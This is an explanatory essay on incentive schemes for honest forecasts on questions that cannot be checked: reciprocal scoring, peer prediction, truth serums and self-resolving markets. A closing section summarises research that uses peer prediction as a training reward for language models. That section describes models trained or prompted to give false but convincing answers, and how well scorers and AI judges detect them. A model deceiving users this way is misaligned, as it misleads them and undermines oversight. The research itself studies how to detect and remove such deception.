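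Only the study's forecasts of total deaths could be checked directly against what happened, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000 in the whole year.

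We can't attribute the miss to reciprocal scoring, because other forecasts from that summer made similar errors for 2020 and the study had no comparison group paid for accuracy. The ranking of policies may still be right, since an error in the baseline can affect every option alike. The estimates of lives saved are less likely to be right, because a policy that prevents a tenth of deaths saves more people when more would otherwise die. The misses also show that two teams of excellent forecasters can agree with each other and be badly wrong.

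### Safeguards and their limits

Karger and colleagues say that the method is "not knave-proof" and discuss four ways it could fail. In one, a forecaster expects the other team to be biased and copies the bias. Their answer is to recruit only people with strong records, and to make sure everyone knows it, so that nobody expects a bias worth copying. Astral Codex Ten explains that if many participants are weak, the good forecasters will predict weak answers and give those answers themselves.

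A good record makes individual bias less likely but can't rule out errors that everyone shares. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They consider this a more serious problem for questions about untried policies, where no outcome will reveal the mistake.

Karger and colleagues' second concern is private information. A forecaster who has read an obscure article in a foreign language might ignore it because she doubts the other team knows about it. The researchers propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

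That calculation depends on how obscure the information is. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team will miss the article about 60% of the time. The chances also aren't independent, since a team in which nobody reads Finnish will probably miss everything published in Finnish. Even if one member finds the article, it affects the median only if she persuades many of her teammates. The method therefore gives people the least incentive to look for the evidence that is hardest to find, which may be the most valuable to a sponsor who has already read the published studies.

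The researchers recommend countering laziness by recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and holding a contest within each team for the best written reasons. Outside judges would score the reasons on their creativity, logic and evidence. This would probably help, but part of the reward would then come from a judge's opinion of the work instead of from agreement.

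Collusion is the remaining danger. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number in advance and skip the research. Karger and colleagues propose keeping team membership secret, monitoring the discussions, and either using more than two teams or comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of other teams.

In a survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median, even if inaccurate, seemed a good guide to the other team's. Four people had suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information it lacked.

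These answers suggest that r was well below 1 for most of the forecasters, since they cared about being right as well as about the bonus. That is reassuring for tournaments with people like them. But much of the honesty may have come from the forecasters' own motives, and a developer can't assume that a model trained only on the reward has those motives.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

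Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock planned to apply these ideas to threats to humanity's survival. For each tournament question about an outcome decades away, forecasters would also predict the other team's answer. They proposed testing their hypothesis that accuracy declines more slowly over long horizons when forecasters know they will be scored against others' answers within days.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran such a tournament from June to October 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Unlike in reciprocal scoring, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what the others would say. A forecaster with unusual evidence could therefore report both her real belief and the consensus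 she expected. But paying her for predicting the other participants' answers gives her a reason to improve her own forecast only if doing so also helps her predict those answers.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts well. Experts and superforecasters still stayed far apart, with median estimates of 6% and 1%, respectively, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had much effect on the other's views during four months of discussion. Reciprocal scoring assumes that careful forecasters converge, but many careful people in this tournament looked at the same arguments and did not.

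The answer then depends on the choice of panel. Someone paid to match the superforecasters would have done best to say 1%, and someone paid to match the experts, 6%. To choose the right panel, the sponsor would have to know which group was right about the question she was trying to answer.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best estimated a 0.4% chance, and the fifth who predicted worst estimated 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

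A simpler explanation is that people assume most others think as they do. If 80 people in a group of 100 believe the risk is 1%, the other 20 believe it is 20%, and everyone makes this assumption, the majority will predict the group's median perfectly and the minority will miss by 19 points, whichever side is right about the risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the first. If this explanation is right, a sponsor who trusted the people best at predicting others' forecasts would be giving extra weight to the majority.

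The way a question is asked could also skew everyone's answers in the same direction. In a survey of the public, mentioned in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. But if the percentage format did raise everyone's answers, comparing those answers with each other wouldn't reveal it.

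### What the first outcomes show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports the decision to pay people for matching a median instead of a single expert's forecast.

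That median would have been a poor target for questions about AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. But both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

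The Olympiad question shows how rewarding forecasters for matching a panel can reverse their ranking. Suppose it were a yes-or-no question, and one person had said 50% while another had copied the superforecasters' 2.3%. Scored against the outcome, the first has a Brier loss of 0.25 and the second a loss of 0.95. Scored against the panel in 2022, the first would have lost 0.23 and the second nothing. The person with the better forecast would have received the smaller reward, and nobody would have known this for three years.

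A sponsor also can't yet use short-range results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of existential risk. This weakens the argument for choosing a panel by its short-range record, although the sample is only 38 questions and the next large group won't resolve until 2030. A more direct test of reciprocal scoring would compare how well people predicted one another's forecasts in 2022 with how accurate their own forecasts were. If the best predictors of others' forecasts were also the most accurate, a sponsor would have some reason to use that skill as an early indicator of accuracy on longer-range questions.

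Some evidence comes from shorter questions. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts has identified good forecasters almost as effectively as scoring them on outcomes. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have since developed a test to find skilled forecasters without running a full tournament.

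Reciprocal scoring can identify skilled forecasters more easily than it can reward honest answers. Someone who can predict the consensus on next month's oil price probably understands the oil market, and an organizer can learn this while recording the forecaster's own prediction separately. But if a forecaster's pay for a fifty-year forecast depends on matching the consensus, she has a reason to withhold whatever she knows that the others don't.

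## Peer prediction, truth serums and self-resolving markets

Peer prediction rules are meant to avoid the penalty that reciprocal scoring places on unusual evidence. They score a forecaster on how well her report helps predict what others will report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the method for product ratings, journal reviews and other opinions that nobody can check against facts, and for cases where the outcome comes too late to motivate today's raters.

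Suppose a government asks two reviewers whether a policy such as the child allowance will work. Both start out thinking the chances are even. Each then studies the proposal and comes away with a good or a bad sign, which is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The method has three steps:

1. Each reviewer privately reports "good" or "bad".
2. The organizer works out what each report implies about the other one. If one reviewer saw a good sign, the chance that the other did too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.
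3. The organizer treats that 68% as the first reviewer's forecast of the second reviewer's report, and gives it a logarithmic score.

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who saw a good sign and reports it has an expected score of 0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32 = −0.63. If she says "bad" instead, the organizer scores her as if she had forecast a 32% chance of "good", and her expected score falls to −0.90. The organizer can add a constant to make the payments positive.

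Paying reviewers for matching answers would also make honesty best here, but it fails when one answer is usually more common. In an example from Miller and colleagues, 85% of raters have a good experience with a high-quality product and 45% with a low-quality one. Even a rater who had a bad experience thinks the next person is 54% likely to have a good one, so if she were paid for matching, she would report a good experience. Under the logarithmic score, she expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying, because a report of "good" is scored as a 71% forecast that the next rater will also say "good", which is higher than she believes.

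The organizer must know the prior odds and how reliable the signs are to do the second step. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. A website with thousands of rated films can do that, but nobody has a record of how well reviewers judge the fifty-year effects of child allowances.

### A lazy agreement that pays better

If both reviewers always say "good" without reading anything, each scores ln 0.68 = −0.39, which is higher than the −0.63 that honest reviewers score. Neither gains by switching, because a reviewer who says "bad" when the other says "good" scores −1.14. Always saying "good" is therefore an equilibrium, as honesty is, but it gives both reviewers a higher score for less work.

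Paying more per point doesn't solve the problem. When the other reviewer is honest, reading the proposal raises a reviewer's expected score from −0.76 to −0.63. If reading takes $10 worth of her time, the organizer has to pay about $74 per point to cover that. But at that rate, always saying "good" pays about $18 more than honesty, and the reviewers also save the $10.

Miller and colleagues report signs of such laziness at Slashdot, a news site where users earned points for rating comments. Staff occasionally saw ratings arrive faster than anyone could have read the comments. One remedy they propose is to make the payments add up to zero, so that raters can't all earn more by colluding. In the example, this would remove the $18 advantage but not the $10 saving.

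Experiments with such rules have had mixed results, according to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016). Participants reported truthfully in some studies, but in a 2014 experiment by Gao and other colleagues, participants colluded on uninformative answers.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works without the organizer knowing any odds in advance. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer then scores

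ln(share of people who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. The score is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey question about whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions to explain why this favors honesty. People who have exaggerated tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who haven't. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and someone who hasn't expects the same of "no". Each does best by answering truthfully, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

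The policy example gives the same result if there are many reviewers. Those who saw a good sign predict that 68% of reviewers will say "good", and the rest predict 32%. If the policy really works, 80% say "good" while the geometric mean of the predictions is 58.5%, so "good" scores 0.31 and "bad" scores −0.62. If the policy doesn't work, these scores are reversed. A reviewer with a good sign thinks the policy is 80% likely to work, so she expects to score 0.13 if she is honest and −0.43 if she lies. If everyone always says "good" and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero.

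Honest reviewers now score higher than those who follow the lazy agreement, but only on this part of the score. The full method also scores the predictions. If the two parts count equally, the scores of all reviewers add up to zero, so honest reviewers earn no more on average than lazy ones, even though they have to do the reading.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that participants have a common prior and update it correctly, using their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, so people with the same opinion make the same prediction. It also assumes that the group is so large that no single answer affects the shares. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets all these conditions, since the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably. They have better evidence that people use their own views to estimate other people's. In a 1977 experiment, students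 who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than students who were not.

An expert with unusual evidence may not think this way. Suppose a demographer has data on the child allowance that almost nobody else has seen. The data convince her that the policy will work, but she expects only 20% of reviewers to agree and expects the group to predict 20% too. Her honest answer then has an expected score of about zero, so the truth serum gives her no particular reason to reveal what she knows.

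### Laboratory and field tests

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum on 133 people, using a list of 72 names and terms from fields such as art, philosophy and the life sciences, 24 of which they had invented. Participants said which items they recognized and predicted how many others would claim to recognize each. In the truth serum group, the top-scoring third won $25 each. In the control group, a random third did. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

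The truth serum group claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than the control group did, but about as many of the real ones. This was true even of those earning the 10 cents. They also spent longer on the survey, 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds.

The researchers had told the truth serum group that the method rewards honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it. That message alone could have encouraged honesty. But in another of their experiments, people received the payments without an explanation and claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the scores. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath to answer honestly.

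Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* turns the idea into a simple market. People answer a yes-or-no question and then buy or sell one unit of an asset whose value depends on the share who say "yes". The price is the share that was expected beforehand. In the policy example, the asset would cost 50 cents, and a reviewer with a good sign would buy it because she expects it to be worth 68 cents. In one experiment, this payment led people to seek out costly information for a simple prediction task and reveal it. In a second experiment, held online, it made people more likely to admit to stigmatized behavior that they could easily have denied. But if everyone agreed to say "yes" and buy, the asset would be worth $1 and each person would make 50 cents.

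These tests mostly asked people about things they already knew, such as whether they recognized a name, or asked them to make simple predictions. Judging a child allowance takes much more work, so people would be more tempted to skip that work.

### Agreement beyond chance

An organizer who has many similar questions can detect constant answers by comparing reports across questions. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, describe a rule of this kind for two hospitals that label the same medical images as benign or malignant. Each hospital earns

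(share of matches on the same image) − (share of matches between different images)

If the two policy reviewers judge many policies honestly, their answers about the same policy match 68% of the time, and their answers about unrelated policies match 50% of the time. Each reviewer earns the difference, which averages 0.18. If both always say "good", their answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Random answers also earn nothing on average.

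Kong and colleagues interpret the payment as an estimate of a kind of mutual information, which measures how much one reviewer's answers reveal about the other's. A reviewer who ignores some of her evidence or adds random errors can only reduce this information, so under the paper's assumptions honest reporting earns the most. The reviewers could earn the same amount if both swapped "good" and "bad" throughout, but they would have no reason to.

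The rule assumes that the questions all look alike beforehand and that each participant receives them in a random order, but real policies differ in ways everyone knows about. If the list were half famous successes and half famous failures, two reviewers could repeat each policy's reputation and earn 0.50 without reading the proposals.

### Coordinating on the wrong signal

Gao and colleagues base a general objection on this weakness. They point out that a student grading another student's essay can see its length, formatting and grammar at a glance. These features may have little to do with how good the essay is, but because every grader can see them, graders can agree by reporting on them alone.

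Suppose reviewers can tell from a quick look whether a policy proposal is well written, with 90% accuracy, and that the quality of the writing is unrelated to whether the policy works. Two reviewers who report their quick impression of the writing agree 82% of the time, compared with 68% for two who read the proposal. The table shows each reviewer's expected score before subtracting anything for the effort of reading.

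| Payment rule | Honest judgment | Always "good" | Quick impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, logarithmic score | −0.63 | −0.39 | −0.52 |
| Truth serum, score for answers | 0.13 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.18 | 0 | 0.32 |

The truth serum and the multi-question rule both discourage constant answers, but every rule in the table rewards the quick impression more than honest judgment.

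Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any rule that uses only the participants' reports and doesn't require the organizer to know in advance how the reports are distributed. No such rule can guarantee that honest reporting of the signal that takes more effort to obtain is the best-paid equilibrium in every setting. Suppose people would report either of two signals honestly under the rule, and one pays at least as well as the other. Payments depend only on the reports, not on which signal they came from, so the better-paid signal may be the one that takes less effort. In that case, everyone is better off reporting it.

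The theorem proves that such settings exist, not that they are common or that people will find the shortcut. If reviewers agreed on writing quality only 60% of the time, they would earn more by judging honestly under all three rules, at least before accounting for the effort of reading. But an organizer who sees only the reports can't tell whether reviewers agree because they all read the studies or because they all noticed the same polished summary.

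### Checking a few answers against the truth

Gao and colleagues recommend comparing a few reports with those of trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants who grade some of the essays themselves. With probability *p*, the organizer checks a report and pays according to how well it agrees with the trusted one. Otherwise the organizer pays a fixed amount whatever the report says. Careful work is worthwhile if

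*p* × (expected pay for a careful report − expected pay for the best careless one) > cost of care

Suppose the organizer checks some reports against an evaluator who knows the truth, and for those pays $100 times the reviewer's rate of agreement beyond chance. A careful reviewer matches the evaluator 80% of the time when both judge the same policy and 50% of the time when they judge different ones, so she expects $30 from a check. Someone who reports a quick impression expects nothing. If reading a policy costs the reviewer $10, the organizer has to check just over a third of the reports to make careful, honest reporting each reviewer's best choice, whatever the others do. Paying $1,000 instead of $100 would lower that share to about 3%.

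It might seem that paying for agreement with other reviewers on the unchecked reports would reduce the number of checks needed. Gao and colleagues show that it generally doesn't. Suppose the organizer pays $100 times the agreement beyond chance on those reports, and everybody reports a quick impression. They each earn $32 per unchecked report. A reviewer who does the reading instead earns nothing on the unchecked reports, because her answers no longer match the others'. She benefits only if

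30*p* − 10 > 32(1 − *p*)

which requires checking 68% of the reports. Even to make honesty pay better when the whole group switches together, the organizer would have to check 55%. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer prediction rules they examined never reduces the checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium below the number needed with fixed payments.

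They had already used checks with fixed rewards to grade students' work, and report that the system worked well in a large class over three years. They also describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Trusted graders check the students in the top layer, and a peer prediction rule sets the rewards for the students below. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does each layer beneath it.

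Spot checks, like replications of a few randomly chosen studies, work only for questions that somebody can answer in time, so they can't be used for the allowance's fifty-year effect. An organizer could mix long-range questions with checkable ones, but reviewers can easily see that a question about 2076 has no answer yet, so the checks would encourage careful work only on the questions that can be checked.

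### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market in which a later participant's forecast takes the place of the truth. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own evidence and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. When it ends, the last forecast becomes the reference.
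4. The last *k* forecasters receive a fixed fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast toward the reference, or loses money for moving it away.

If a forecaster changes the market's probability from q₀ to q and the reference turns out to be r, she earns

r·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Raising the forecast for the child allowance from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.10 if it ends at 30%.

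The random ending solves a problem that Miller and colleagues had noticed in the version of their method where raters report in sequence. The final rater has nobody after her to be scored against, so she has no reason to make an effort. The rater before her then can't rely on the final report, so that rater loses the incentive too, and so on back to the first. In Srinivasan and colleagues' market, no forecaster knows whether she will be among the last, so each has some chance of receiving a scored payment.

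The last forecaster is a useful stand-in for the truth because she has seen every earlier report and has evidence of her own. If an earlier forecaster reports honestly and later forecasters believe her, her best guess of the final forecast is her own current belief. She doesn't have to move her report toward what everyone already knew, as she would under reciprocal scoring, because the last forecaster will have seen her report.

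But because the second forecaster sees the first one's forecast, the first can also mislead her. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence can lead her to either 49% or 99%. The second and last forecaster has almost no evidence of her own. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence points to 49%. If she reports 49%, both forecasts end up near 49% and her score against the final forecast is −0.69. If she reports 99%, the second forecaster believes her, the market ends near 99% and her score rises to about −0.06, because agreement on a confident forecast scores higher than agreement on an uncertain one.

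The remedy is to make sure that at least *k* forecasters with new evidence come between her and the reference. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, whatever she reports, the final forecast she should expect differs from her true belief by at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence has, whether the true answer is yes or no, and 1 − δ measures how much the evidence when the answer is yes resembles the evidence when it is no. If each piece of evidence points to the true answer 80% of the time, η is 0.2 and 1 − δ is 0.8. If it does so 60% of the time, η is 0.4 and 1 − δ is 0.98.

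The table shows how large *k* must be to keep the difference below one percentage point. The last two columns assume the organizer wants an average of about 20 forecasters to receive scored payments.

| How often each sign is right | Forecasters needed (*k*) | Average size of market | Chance of a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 41 | 40% |
| 60% | 149 | 169 | 59% |

In the first row, if the market stands at 50%, a forecaster can gain at most about 0.015 by lying, while an honest report earns about 0.19 on average. Besides this approximate honesty result, Srinivasan and colleagues prove an exact one for evidence that comes in a limited number of distinct forms. A liar then has to pretend that she saw a different form, and with enough later forecasters every such lie loses money.

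The market therefore needs many participants when each knows only a little, as is likely when the question is what effects the allowance will have in fifty years. The fixed fees also weaken the incentive to do research, much as random annulment does in ordinary forecasting.

### What the market assumes

The proofs assume that all forecasters have a common prior, want to maximize their expected payment, reason perfectly and know all this about one another. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw. Given the true answer, each forecaster's evidence must be independent of the others', and each must have at least a minimum amount of evidence.

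The independence assumption is hard to satisfy for the child allowance because most forecasters would read the same few studies. If one of those studies overstates the benefits, the twentieth person to read it would still count as a new source of evidence in the model. The forecast could become more confident without becoming more accurate, and the last forecaster would share the error instead of exposing it. Even if she realized that everyone had read the same study, she would know little more than the first forecaster did.

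The model also leaves out the cost of gathering evidence, which Srinivasan and colleagues list as a question for future work. This cost matters when comparing honest forecasting with the lazy agreement, in which every forecaster repeats the same number. Under that agreement, everyone whose payment depends on the reference earns zero, except possibly the first. Honest forecasters expect to earn more, but their reward still has to cover the cost of their research.

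Some variants of the design have worse equilibria. An organizer could pay people sooner by scoring each forecaster against the person a fixed number of places later. But if that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each then appears to correct the previous forecast completely and agrees perfectly with the forecast she is scored against, which earns an unlimited payment. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

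### Manipulation and taking the question at face value

Suppose a campaign group wants a high forecast for the child allowance. If the true outcome settled the market, better-informed traders could profit by correcting the group's forecasts. In a market that settles on its own price, the group can profit if it controls the final price, and anyone who corrects its forecasts may lose money.

Ending the market at random makes this harder, because the group can't plan to arrive last. If its members make up 5% of forecasters and arrive in random order, one of them will make the last forecast only 5% of the time. But the group's earlier forecasts also have influence, because honest forecasters learn from them. In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, forecasters accept any report that real evidence could have produced.

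The share of manipulators needed to mislead the market depends on how reliable the honest forecasters' evidence is. Suppose the allowance won't work, but every manipulator reports as though she had seen a good sign. If honest forecasters' signs are right 80% of the time, false good signs outweigh the honest evidence once manipulators make up more than 37.5% of the forecasters. If the signs are right only 60% of the time, about 17% is enough. Below these levels, honest evidence tends to win in a large market and lying is expensive, since a manipulator who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% loses 0.92 if the market ends near zero. Above these levels, honest forecasters tend to lose money.

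A more basic problem arises even if nobody cheats. The payment formula contains only forecasts, so it would work equally well if everyone were answering a different question. If all the forecasters took "Will the allowance work?" to mean "Will economists come to approve of it?", honest forecasts of economists' approval would also be an equilibrium, for the same reasons.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will usually answer the question as written, because its content is the only thing they can all expect one another to notice, which makes it the natural thing to coordinate on. They call this the "face value" hypothesis. In a laboratory experiment, they compared markets that settled on something inside the market with ordinary markets that settled on outside events, and found that trading could be highly similar in both.

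That is encouraging for forecasts that nobody has a strong reason to distort. But Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call their experiment a case study, and similar trading in one laboratory doesn't show that the convention would survive a well-funded campaign. The experiment also didn't test the market designed later by Srinivasan and colleagues, who say the most important next step is to test it on real forecasters, using both questions that can be resolved and questions that can't.

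### Letting later experts settle the question

An organizer can also appoint people to judge the forecasts later. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organizer with *k* trusted forecasters could put them last in the market. The forecasters just before them would then have good reason to be honest, and so would everyone earlier. A sponsor could go further and announce that an expert panel will settle the question after studying evidence that isn't available yet.

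Slashdot tried a simple form of later evaluation, in which "meta-moderators" rated the ratings that ordinary moderators gave to comments. Miller and colleagues objected that the meta-moderators could have spent their time rating more comments. They also argued that the system only shifts the problem of motivation from the moderators to the meta-moderators. The class that Gao and colleagues describe largely avoided both problems, because trusted graders looked at only a sample of the work and the teaching staff already had their own reasons to grade carefully.

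For the child allowance, a sponsor could appoint a panel to meet in 2036, examine ten years of data and state the probability that the policy will have reduced child poverty by 2076. The sponsor would then score today's forecasts against the panel's probability. If a forecaster expects the panel to be honest and to know everything she knows, she does best to report her own belief. But if she expects the panel to be biased, she does best to copy the bias, as under reciprocal scoring.

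Miller and colleagues discuss a similar danger using an economic model of "yes men", employees who know something about what their boss is likely to think. No scoring rule can fully separate such an employee's own judgment from her guess about the boss's. Choosing the panel at random after the forecasts are in would make individual members' opinions harder to predict, but it would not do the same for an opinion that most experts share.

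A panel that meets later can draw on more evidence. By 2036, a panel would have seen children grow up with the allowance, so a forecaster could profit by understanding the policy better than experts do today. A panel that met next month could pay her much sooner, but it would have little evidence that she lacked, and she might earn more by studying its members' past articles than by studying the allowance.

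## Training language models on each other's answers

Peer prediction needs many participants to answer the same question separately, and language models are much cheaper than people. A developer can ask a thousand copies of a model about the child allowance without showing them one another's answers, and use a payment rule as the training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a model this way and tested how well the reward resists deception.

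### Scoring an answer by what it helps predict

The method uses a separate model, the scorer, and works as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. The scorer reads the question and assigns a probability to what one participant, the target, wrote.
3. The scorer then reads the answer of another participant, the source, and assigns a new probability to the target's answer.
4. The source earns ln(new probability / old probability).
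5. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and averages each one's earnings.
6. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the developer trains a model to prefer the first.

The scorer is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program reads these probabilities directly, and the scorer doesn't have to state them. The prompt calls the source Alice and the target Bob, and shows how both answered three earlier questions so that the scorer can learn how Bob's answers relate to Alice's.

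The policy reviewers from the previous section have signs that are right 80% of the time. Without the source's answer, the scorer gives "good" a 50% chance. If the source says "good", the chance rises to 68%. A source whose answer matches the target's scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31, and one whose answer doesn't match scores -0.45. Honesty scores 0.07 on average and lying scores -0.21. If everyone always says "good", the scorer can predict that without the source's answer, so everyone scores zero and lazy agreement no longer scores higher than honesty. But reviewers who all report their quick impression of the writing score 0.22 each, more than three times as much as honest ones.

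### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium if all participants and scorers share a prior and the scorers earn a logarithmic score for their predictions. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. This is because a source's expected reward equals the mutual information between its answer and the other answers, and distorting an answer can't add information.

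This doesn't rule out participants reporting a quick impression, because in the theorem each participant has only one private answer, which it can report or distort. It can't choose between a careful judgment and a signal that takes less effort and that everyone else can also see.

A further theorem drops the common prior and assumes only that the participants' and scorers' priors are random draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of scorers are both at least

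16(I + L)/ε · ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and L limits how far two priors can differ about the probability of an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. If a question has four options and nobody ever gives any of them less than a 1% chance, I and L are each about 4.6. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and as many scorers, and an ε of 0.1 is already more than an honest reviewer earned in the example. The main training experiment used four participants and one scorer. Far fewer than 7,500 may be enough in practice, but only experiments can show this.

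### Restoring a model trained to deceive

The researchers collected 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. Every question had a rule for checking answers, but the researchers hid these rules from the scorer. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to give false but convincing answers. The scorer, SmolLM-135M, was about a sixtieth the size of each participant.

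They then trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it further on 120,000 pairs chosen by the peer prediction score restored most of the lost accuracy. Pairs chosen by an AI judge that graded each answer from 1 to 10 restored less, even when the judge was about 50 times the size of the scorer.

The model could already answer these questions before the researchers trained it to deceive, so the retraining only had to restore its earlier behavior. The same training had little effect on ordinary models. The result is therefore encouraging for removing deception, but it is weak evidence that peer prediction can improve a model's judgment of the allowance.

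In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the scorers had between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction worked better as the participants became larger relative to the scorer, even when they were more than 100 times its size. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

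Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong scorer can often predict the target's answer without the source, so the source makes little difference. A weak scorer relies on the source, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The trend also appeared with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, which suggests that the method doesn't simply reward resemblance to an honest majority. It also held for a model that had learned to mislead people after being trained on human approval.

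The detailed results are less regular. When a 360-million-parameter scorer compared an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on 78.5% of questions. The figure was 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter scorer and 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter scorer.

### Where peer prediction scores went wrong

Catching deliberate deception is easier than telling correct answers from honest mistakes. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

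| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no fact. But with the largest scorer, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a scorer by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. A developer could choose a scorer for the allowance the same way, but couldn't check whether the best scorer for exam questions was also the best for forecasts.

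Results also varied by subject. Across topics within a field, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect this is because priors differ less in science. If so, the method works worst on questions where people disagree most about what a good answer looks like, such as those about family policy.

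The number of deceptive participants also mattered. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller scorer was less susceptible to this effect. Neither theorem covers several deceptive participants, because both apply only to a participant that deviates alone.

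### Other payment rules for models

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward the models that judge answers. One model writes answers, and several models from different families label each answer correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, the program counts how often both say "correct" (a), how often both say "incorrect" (d), and how often they disagree in each direction (b and c). It calculates ad − bc for two separate batches of answers and multiplies the results.

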